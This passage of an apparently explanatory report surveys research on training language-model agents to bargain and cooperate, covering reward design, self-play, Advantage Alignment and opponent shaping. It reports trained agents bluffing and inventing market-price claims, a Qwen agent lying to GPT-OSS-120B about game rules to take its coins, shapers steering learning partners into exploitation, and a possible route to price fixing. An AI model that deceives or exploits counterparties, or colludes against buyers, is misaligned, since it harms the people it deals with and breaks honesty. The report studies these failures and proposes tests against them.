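| Marketplace (price, as buyer) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

The trained copies averaged 0.62, about the same as GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 but below GPT-5.5, which averaged 0.71. Skills transferred mainly between similar tasks. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score to 0.49, but training on the calendar task lowered the Craigslist score to 0.17 and the job-offer score to 0.31.

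A single model can learn all six tasks if they come in a suitable order. Training that started with the calendar task and ended with job offers averaged 0.63, while an order designed to hurt performance averaged 0.56.

Training changed how the agents bargained. In one logged Craigslist negotiation, the item was listed at $275 and the buyer's target was $209. The untrained agent opened at $209 and paid the full $275. The trained agent offered $150, then $165, rejected $250 and settled at $190.

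Trained agents also used more firm language, such as "final offer" or "non-negotiable". They generally stayed polite, and in two tasks they became much more so:

| Share of messages | Firm, before → after | Courteous, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CaSiNo | 1% → 11% | 16% → 59% |
| Craigslist | 3% → 23% | 53% → 51% |
| Job offer | 2% → 43% | 35% → 40% |
| Deal or No Deal | 2% → 2% | 8% → 36% |

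Some of this firmness was probably bluff, because the reward depended only on the outcome and didn't penalise false statements. Imitation also increased the share of Craigslist messages that cited market prices from 3.7% to 29.6%. The agents had no market data and made up some of these references, which Hua and colleagues count as a limitation. Anyone who uses such a reward should check the agent's factual claims separately, since a lie that gets a better price will otherwise be mistaken for bargaining skill.

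### A larger total or a larger share?

When two agents bargain only over a price, training can increase the total surplus only by getting them to reach more of the deals that would produce one. After imitation training, the 14B seller took a larger share of the surplus but cut the total by about half. Reinforcement learning then restored nearly all of the lost surplus.

When there are several buyers, the seller's choice of buyer also affects the total surplus. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the seller's cost is $18.75 and two buyers can afford to pay more than that. Selling to the one with a budget of $38.37 creates a surplus of $19.62, while selling to the one with $25.83 creates only $7.08. In the three-buyer test, training almost certainly increased the total surplus, because the seller closed more than twice as many deals and nearly all were with the richest buyer. With five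 buyers, the effect is unclear, because the seller closed slightly fewer deals than before training, but more of them were with the richest buyer.

Tabacof and Joglekar provide the most direct evidence, because they measured both sides' results. The table shows how each side's result changed, counting only negotiations that ended in a deal both before and after training:

| | Lower rate: seller | Buyer | Total | Tripled rate: seller | Buyer | Total |
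|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | +0.025 | −0.013 | +0.011 | +0.034 | −0.011 | +0.023 |
| 4.5B | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 | +0.088 | −0.055 | +0.033 |
| 12B | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31B | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |

At the lower rate, around nine tenths of the 12B and 31B sellers' gains came at the buyer's expense, and the small increases in the combined total for buyer and seller could be due to chance. At the tripled rate, about half of the sellers' gains came at the buyer's expense and the rest came from better trades. Training mostly raised the seller's share, but in some runs it also increased the total.

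The reward explains why a larger total is only a by-product. Return to the example in which A trades coffee for B's tea. Three possible rewards for A would rank the trades differently:

| Trade | Gains of A and B | A's own gain | Joint gain | Win or lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 coffee for 1 tea | 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 coffee for 4 tea | 10, 2 | 10 | 12 | 1 |
| 4 coffee for 4 tea | 8, 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 |

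An agent that learns from its own gain will move from the first trade to the second, which also triples the joint gain. It has no reason to go on to the full swap, which would lower its own gain. A joint reward favours the full swap, while a win-or-lose reward scores it as a draw, no better than not trading.

*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) uses a joint reward. Two agents with different personas discuss a problem, and a judge model scores their final answer from 0 to 5, with 0 if they don't agree in time. Neither agent can raise this score just by taking more from the other, but the reward gives them a reason to agree even when one of them ought to refuse. A persuasive answer might also fool the judge, which is easier to fool than a program that calculates profit.

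### Early results from self-play

A model can also learn by bargaining with itself. In an early test of this, *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) repeatedly had a model play Deal or No Deal with itself, filtered the games and trained the model on those that remained, using cooperative, competitive and mixed objectives. Scores rose 14- to 17-fold in self-play and 2.5- to 6-fold with people. The multiples are so large partly because the models played badly at first, but the gains with people show that the models had learned more than conventions that work only between copies of the same model.

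Wang, Luo and colleagues' later *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) found that self-play can stall. 4B and 8B models played negotiation games in which whoever ended up with more won. Eventually nearly all games ended the same way, so the advantages shrank towards zero and learning stopped, as in a GRPO group with four identical results. The 4B model's win rate against a fixed Gemini 2.0 opponent fell, although its training reward looked good.

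Wang and colleagues' method detects when results become too uniform, then gives rare outcomes more weight and common ones less. In the trading game, it raised the 4B model's average win rate against three outside models to 32%, compared with 17–21% for earlier methods. However, the model still isn't rewarded for trades that benefit both sides equally. The next section covers the further problems that arise when the model's training partners are learning too.

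### Why a better negotiator may yield less

An agent that learns from its own gain has a reason to yield only when yielding gets it a better result later. How readily it yields depends partly on the reward for failing to reach a deal. Suppose a seller can accept an offer that gives it a reward of 0.05, or hold out and either get 0.5 or lose the deal. If losing the deal gives a reward of 0, holding out is better on average when it works more than 10% of the time. If losing the deal gives −0.3, as in Tabacof and Joglekar's study, holding out has to work more than about 44% of the time. The sellers in that study closed nearly every deal, with the smallest model the main exception.

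| | Profitable deal | No deal | Deal at a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* | Own share | 0 | 0 |
| Hua and colleagues, Marketplace | Own share | 0 | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Own profit, scaled | 0 | −1 |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | Own result | −0.3 | No minimum set |

The first three columns of numbers here cover only the main outcome, not the extra points for format. A developer who wants an agent that can refuse a bad deal should set a clear penalty for losses and avoid a large penalty for walking away.

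Hua and colleagues' calendar agent is an example of yielding less outside a market. Its reward is 1 for its user's favourite time slot and 0 for either the worst slot that both people have free or no meeting at all. The calendar-trained agent got its user the best slot 38% of the time, compared with 16% for a version trained only on Marketplace, but it arranged a meeting in only 74% of cases, compared with 92%. This reward scores a missed meeting the same as a meeting in the worst shared slot. For many meetings, the user would rather attend at an inconvenient time than not meet, and the other person loses the meeting too.

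Training also teaches agents to withhold information. Before training, the Marketplace buyer revealed its budget or maximum price in 62% of its opening messages, and afterwards it almost never did. This secrecy helps a buyer haggle, but on the computing cluster, the sensible plan depends on Rosa's agent telling the others that Friday would suit her just as well. An agent with a good buyer's habits might hide this and ask for something in return for waiting, or hold out for tokens tonight that Rosa doesn't need.

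None of these studies tested its trained models on a shared lake or computing budget, so we don't know how far such habits carry over to those settings. But training the calendar agent also changed how it handled other bargaining tasks, so a developer who trains an agent to bargain should repeat the tests of restraint and turn-taking afterwards and compare the results with the untrained model's.

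## Training a model to cooperate with partners that adapt

Most of the bargaining studies trained a model against fixed partners. When several agents learn at once, each agent's behaviour changes what the others learn. Ordinary reinforcement learning ignores this effect, and in a social dilemma the agents often all become greedy.

### Why learners drive each other to defect

Take the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose two agents each cooperate in 80% of rounds, whatever the other did before. An agent then averages 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 points when it cooperates and 5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 4.2 when it defects, so training makes both agents defect more. Defecting still pays more as they become less cooperative:

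| Both agents cooperate | Points for cooperating | Points for defecting | Average per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 2.4 | 4.2 | 2.76 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.56 |
| Never | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Every step looks like an improvement to the agent that takes it, yet both end up with 1 point per round instead of 2.76.

A partner that plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, would stop this slide. Over ten rounds with such a partner, an agent earns 30 points by always cooperating and only 14 by always defecting. But an agent that assumes its partner's behaviour is fixed has no reason to learn tit-for-tat itself, because it sees no benefit in rewarding or punishing that behaviour.

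The partner changes during training. If agent A defects while B cooperates, B gets nothing, and B's next training update makes it less cooperative. A then scores fewer points in later games, but A's own update counts only the points from games it has already played.

Researchers knew about this problem long before language-model agents. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) traces it to experiments from 2017 in which independent learners defected even though cooperation would have earned them higher rewards. A year later, a method called LOLA had agents calculate how their moves would alter their partner's next learning step, and these agents learned tit-for-tat. Such methods are called opponent shaping because one agent influences what another learns.

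### Ordinary training makes language models greedy

Language models might have escaped this problem, because they have read a great deal about fairness and often start out cooperative. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this with three two-player games of ten rounds each:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are those above. The prompt doesn't name the game, and the choices are labelled A and B.
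- **Splitting items without talk.** The agents divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both can see all the values. They say at the same moment how many of each they want.
- **Trust-and-Split.** The agents divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and coins are worth 10 each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Both send a message before they make their demands, so they can tell the truth about their hands or lie.

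In the last two games, agents get what they ask for if there is enough. Otherwise, the software divides the items in proportion to their demands. With a quantity of *q* and demands of *p<sub>a</sub>* and *p<sub>b</sub>*, agent *a* receives

*q* × *p<sub>a</sub>* / max(*q*, *p<sub>a</sub>* + *p<sub>b</sub>*)

If both agents demand all ten coins in Trust-and-Split, each gets five. Five coins are worth 50 to the agent with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the agent with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other gets all ten coins, worth 100, and the average is 50. Each agent is equally likely to get the winning hand, so yielding with the losing hand works like taking turns.

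Piche and colleagues trained small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with a version of GRPO in which each agent pursued its own points. Every model became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models' scores started above the score for greedy play and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, the models learned to tell each other the truth about their hands but still demand all the coins.

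A greedy agent can also learn to cheat a larger model. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent against GPT-OSS-120B, which stayed fixed and used its low reasoning setting. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began winning at its partner's expense. In some games, Qwen told GPT-OSS that scissors beat rock and claimed the coins on that basis, and GPT-OSS agreed. In the transcript the researchers examined, GPT-OSS's reasoning dealt with arithmetic and didn't mention that its partner might be lying. The same trick worked on GPT-5 Nano in a single run.

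The obvious remedy is to reward both agents for their combined points. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way averaged 49.9 points out of a possible 50 with each other. But against greedy agents they got 17.5 while the greedy agents got 50.6, and they would have earned more by being greedy themselves.

### Advantage Alignment

LOLA would be hard to use on a language model, because doubling the number of parameters quadruples the computation. Piche and colleagues instead adapted a cheaper method from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. It assumes that a partner tends to choose whatever brings it the most, and it changes only the credit that an agent gets for each move. The update for agent 1 is proportional to

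E<sub>*τ*</sub> [ Σ<sub>*t*=0</sub><sup>∞</sup> *γ<sup>t</sup>* ( *A<sub>t</sub>*<sup>1</sup> + *A<sub>t</sub>*<sup>2</sup> *βγ* Σ<sub>*k* < *t*</sub> *γ*<sup>*t*−*k*</sup> *A<sub>k</sub>*<sup>1</sup> ) ∇<sub>*θ*<sup>1</sup></sub> log *π<sub>t</sub>*<sup>1</sup> ]

The raised 1 and 2 label the agents and are not powers.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E<sub>*τ*</sub> | The average over games *τ* played by the current agents |
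| *γ* | A number below 1 that gives less weight to distant rounds |
| *A<sub>t</sub>*<sup>1</sup> | Agent 1's advantage in round *t*: how much better than average things went for it from that round on |
| *A<sub>t</sub>*<sup>2</sup> | The same for its partner |
| Σ<sub>*k* < *t*</sub> *γ*<sup>*t*−*k*</sup> *A<sub>k</sub>*<sup>1</sup> | Agent 1's advantages in earlier rounds, with recent ones counting most |
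| *β* | The strength of the added part; at 0, this is ordinary training |
| ∇<sub>*θ*<sup>1</sup></sub> log *π<sub>t</sub>*<sup>1</sup> | The change to agent 1's parameters *θ*<sup>1</sup> that makes its move in round *t* more likely |

Ordinary training uses only the first term in the round brackets. The second term multiplies the partner's advantage by how well agent 1 has done so far. This gives extra credit to moves that help the partner when agent 1 has been doing well, and to moves that hurt the partner when agent 1 has been doing badly, since the sign flips. The agent therefore learns to reward partners that treat it well and punish those that don't.

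Suppose that *γ* is 0.9 and *β* is 0.5, and that cooperating in round three has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +3 for its partner. Ordinary training would make cooperation less likely. If agent 1's advantages in the first two rounds were +2 each, the sum over earlier rounds is 0.81 × 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.42. The credit for cooperating is then

−1 + 3 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 3.42 ≈ +3.6

and training makes it more likely. If both earlier advantages were −2, the credit would be about −5.6, and agent 1 would learn to stop cooperating.

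If the strength *β* is too small, the agents become greedy as before. If it is too large, an agent can collect credit by doing badly itself, because two negative advantages multiply to a positive number. The researchers used the smallest value that reliably kept the agents from becoming greedy, which was between 0.5 and 2 depending on the game.

They also made two changes for language models. They estimated advantages by comparing games that started from the same random draws, such as the same hands in Trust-and-Split, so that lucky draws wouldn't be mistaken for skill. And in half of the games, an agent played against an older version of itself, which stopped it from adapting only to how its latest version played.

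### Cooperation without being exploited

The table shows average points per round for Qwen 2.5 7B after eight separate training runs per game. In the item game, the greedy and generous partners are scripts. In Trust-and-Split, they are models that learned from their own points and from the combined points, respectively.

| Agent and partner | Items: agent | Items: partner | Coins: agent | Coins: partner |
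|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 82.5 | 82.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Generous with greedy | 68.3 | 141.7 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 82.0 | 86.5 | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 | 109.8 | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with generous | 134.0 | 102.7 | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The trained agents lost very little to greedy partners, and pairs of trained agents did much better than pairs of greedy ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with cooperators and lost only the first round to a partner that always defected. But the last row shows that they took advantage of partners that never fought back, so a developer who wants an agent to treat such partners fairly would need to add something to the reward.

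The researchers then froze a trained agent and trained a new, selfish agent against it in Trust-and-Split. The same attack had worked on GPT-OSS-120B, but this time the new agent learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned the most points with a partner that punishes greed.

Telling the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce reliable cooperation in the other two games, even though the prompts defined cooperating and defecting.

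Removing parts of the method showed that most of them mattered in only some games. Without the added term, the agents became greedy in every run of all three games. They became greedy in the item game when older versions were removed as partners, and they learned almost nothing in Trust-and-Split without the comparison between matching games.

The method isn't reliable yet, since about two of the eight runs produced a greedy model. If two Trust-and-Split runs scored 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum. A developer could therefore train several models and keep the best, and each run takes only about two days on a single chip. A more serious problem is that all three runs with a different model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text, although the researchers had used Qwen's settings without adjusting them.

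Training also requires knowing how many points each agent earns. A company can get this information when both agents are copies of its own model, but it usually won't know what another company's agent gained from a deal. The model doesn't need this information once it is trained.

### Steering a partner that is still learning

Opponent shaping can also make a partner worse off. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of Gemma 2 2B agents on repeated games with a method called ShapeLLM. One agent, the shaper, plays five 20-round games in a row with a partner that learns after each game. The shaper sees a running count of all outcomes so far but learns only after the fifth game, from its total points across all five. A move in game one can therefore earn the shaper points in game two by changing what the partner learns, and the shaper doesn't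 need to know how the partner learns.

The table shows average points per round after training. In the "Prisoner's dilemma, bonus" version, the shaper gets 6 points for mutual cooperation instead of 3.

| | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, bonus | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

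Exploiting a cooperator earns 4 points in the ordinary version, so the shaper defected almost every time while its partner almost always cooperated. The partner could have earned at least 1 point per round by defecting. The shaper had cooperated often at first, then less in stages. By the end, the partner probably tried defecting too rarely to learn that it would earn more.

The same method produced cooperation in the stag hunt, where both agents do best if they hunt the stag together. In the prisoner's dilemma, it produced cooperation only with the bonus, which makes mutual cooperation the shaper's best outcome. Rewarding the shaper for the combined points wasn't a good substitute, because in the resulting equilibrium the shaper cooperates while its partner defects.

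These results don't depend on the partner being unusually easy to exploit. Shapers did equally well against partners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and an ordinary learner with a similar count of past outcomes didn't learn to exploit any partner in the prisoner's dilemma. But all the agents used the same very small model and chose between two letters without talking.

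This kind of shaping works on an agent whose training continues while it deals with others. A company that keeps training its agents on records of their negotiations could let a competitor influence what they learn. Freezing the model's weights prevents this, although the agent can still adapt to what it reads during a game.

### A mixed pool of partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues on Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team studied this kind of adaptation in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). They trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half of its games with another learner and half with simple scripts drawn at random. A script consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents didn't know who they were playing and had to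 work it out from their partner's moves.

These agents learned to cooperate with each other, even though each one pursued only its own points. If the researchers removed the scripts or told the agents who their partner was, the agents ended up defecting. Weis and colleagues explain the result in three steps and tested each one separately:

1. Playing with many different scripts teaches an agent to recognise its partner's strategy and adjust to it within a single game.
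2. This makes the agent open to extortion. A new agent that trained against a frozen copy learned to make cooperation its victim's best choice while keeping the larger share of the points.
3. When two such extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both learned to do so.

The third step wasn't fully stable. With one of the two training methods, some pairs began to cooperate and later went back to defecting.

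The agents were small recurrent networks with a 128-number memory, trained only on this game, not large language models as VentureBeat describes them. In the same article, the paper's co-author Alexander Meulemans recommends the approach for language models too, using partners with different prompts, training or strategies, and suggests that GRPO would work, but the paper doesn't test this.

Piche and colleagues' results give some reason for caution about relying on a mixed pool of partners. Without the Advantage Alignment term, Qwen didn't learn to cooperate by playing against older versions of itself. But old copies of one model are much more alike than randomly drawn scripts, so this wasn't a fair test of a mixed pool. A better test would train a language model with ordinary GRPO, half the time against a copy of itself and half against random scripts.

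### Rewards for moral conduct

Another approach is to change the agent's reward. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma 2 2B on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on two moral theories. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points. The duty-based reward penalises the agent for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated.

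How an agent should treat a selfish partner depends on which of these rewards it receives. The table shows the agent's reward in one round, first for cooperating and then for defecting. The last column subtracts 3 from the agent's ordinary points when it breaks the norm.

| | Own points | Both players' points | Own points with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner cooperates now and did before | 3 or 5 | 6 or 5 | 3 or 2 |
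| Partner defects now and did before | 0 or 1 | 5 or 2 | 0 or 1 |

An agent rewarded with the sum of both players' points always does better by cooperating, even with a partner that never cooperates. Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian model did cooperate regardless of its partner's behaviour. An agent penalised for betrayal does better by cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector, much as in tit-for-tat. A narrow rule against betrayal can therefore protect an agent better than a general concern for everyone's welfare.

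*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses examples instead of rewards, and a rule inspired by the philosopher Immanuel Kant. The agent gives some weight *w* to the points it would get if its partner adopted the same strategy, and the rest to its expected points:

total = (1 − *w*) × own payoff + *w* × payoff if both do the same

In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent with a weight above 1/2 always cooperates, so a selfish partner can exploit it. At weights between 1/3 and 1/2, the agent exploits partners it expects to cooperate and gives in to those it expects to defect. For example, at a weight of 0.4, an agent that expects cooperation gets a reward of 3 for cooperating and 3.4 for defecting, while one that expects defection gets 1.2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Anyone who designs a moral reward should calculate these values first,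 because a principle that sounds sensible can lead to bad play.

### A cooperative minority

Training every agent in a group is often impossible, because other people control some of them. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked whether a few trained agents can get the rest to cooperate. They used the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each round, the members of each team argue in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Points are multiplied by three in round five, by five in round eight and by ten in round ten.

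The trained members learned by imitation, with no reinforcement learning. The researchers had a larger model, Kimi K2, write arguments for cooperating and trained Qwen3 14B to produce similar ones. The examples came from 10,000 games set in five scenarios, such as a pandemic. The researchers instructed Kimi to end every example with a vote to cooperate, and they filtered out arguments for retaliation. The other team members were unmodified models that received no training during the games and changed their votes because of what they read.

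In stories that weren't part of its training, one trained member in a team of five raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. The trained member's arguments mattered, because the rate was only 38% when it could state its vote but not its reasons. Training on general reasoning problems had little effect, and a whole team of agents trained this way cooperated 31% of the time. Results differed between stories. In one set of five-member games, a single trained agent raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in a story about requests for computing power but only from 32% to 36% in one about a trade war.

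An agent trained to argue for defecting had the opposite effect. When the researchers placed it among Llama 3.1 8B agents, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%.

More cooperation wasn't necessarily good for the team. According to the paper's appendix, the other team in the main experiments always defected. Over a whole game, a team that always cooperates with that opponent loses 150 points, while one that always defects loses 75. The trained agents were good at persuading their teammates, but in the main experiments they persuaded them to accept exploitation, a predictable result of removing retaliation from the examples. The muted test must have used a different opponent, because its reported combined score of 0 at 50% cooperation is impossible against a team that always defects.

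The skill was less useful where agents meet in pairs. In Sugarscape, the food-gathering simulation, agents survive by trading sugar and spice. When all 100 agents were trained, 91.5% of their trades succeeded, compared with 21.6% for unmodified agents with the same selfish instructions. But training only some of the agents had little effect on trades between the rest. These trades succeeded 34.8% of the time without trained agents, 30.2% when trained agents made up 40% of the population, and 38.2% when they made up half.

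### Six checks for a trained model

A developer who has trained a model to cooperate should test whether it learned to do so or only learned to play one game with one partner. The checks below start with the easiest to run, and each should include the untrained model for comparison.

| Check | Training studies in this section that ran it |
|---|---|
| A selfish partner | Piche and colleagues, Weis and colleagues, Tennant and colleagues, Hsing and colleagues |
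| Unfamiliar partners | Hsing and colleagues, and partly Piche and colleagues |
| A new game | Tennant and colleagues, Hsing and colleagues |
| New wording | Tennant and colleagues, Hsing and colleagues |
| Real work | None |
| Harm to outsiders | None |

A script that always defects is enough for a first test against a selfish partner. The model should score only slightly lower than it would by always defecting, and it should cooperate again if the partner does. A harder test is to freeze the model and train a selfish agent against it, as Piche and colleagues did. If that agent learns to exploit the model, agents trained by other people could too.

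Unfamiliar partners should include other companies' models, as well as scripts that the model never met in training. Hsing and colleagues placed their Qwen agents among Llama and Mistral agents, and cooperation rose in nearly every case. Piche and colleagues also used new partners, but those were scripts or other versions of Qwen. The partners should change between rounds, since Tewolde and colleagues found much less cooperation when partners changed. One partner should be too generous, to test whether the model takes advantage of it.

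Tennant and colleagues tested their trained model on four other games with two choices per player. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that these games are too similar to the training game to prove that the model learned a general principle. Hsing and colleagues went further, testing on Sugarscape and a public goods game. In the public goods game, unmodified agents contributed more as the number of trained agents in the group grew. A good new game for testing is one where the habit from training is wrong. For example, an agent that has learned to give way should also be tested on the Battle of the Sexes, where two agents that both give way get nothing.

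**New wording.** Tennant and colleagues tested their agents with relabelled choices, and Hsing and colleagues tested theirs with three new stories. Garcia Segura and colleagues also varied their prompts, but they trained new agents for each version. Their results therefore show that the training method works with other wording, but not that an agent already trained on one wording can handle another. The tester should also vary the language and the payoff sizes, since either can change how often an untrained model cooperates.

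Hsing and colleagues confirmed that their training hadn't made the model worse at mathematics or coding, but nobody has put these trained models in charge of a shared budget. The computing cluster would be a good test because agents there have to decide when to yield and how much, which is very different from choosing between A and B.

A model can pass all the other checks and still harm buyers when it acts as a seller. Companies sustain price-fixing agreements by rewarding partners that cooperate and punishing those that don't, so training with Advantage Alignment might make a model better at price fixing. The tester should let two trained copies sell the same product, measure how much buyers pay above cost, and compare the result with two untrained copies.
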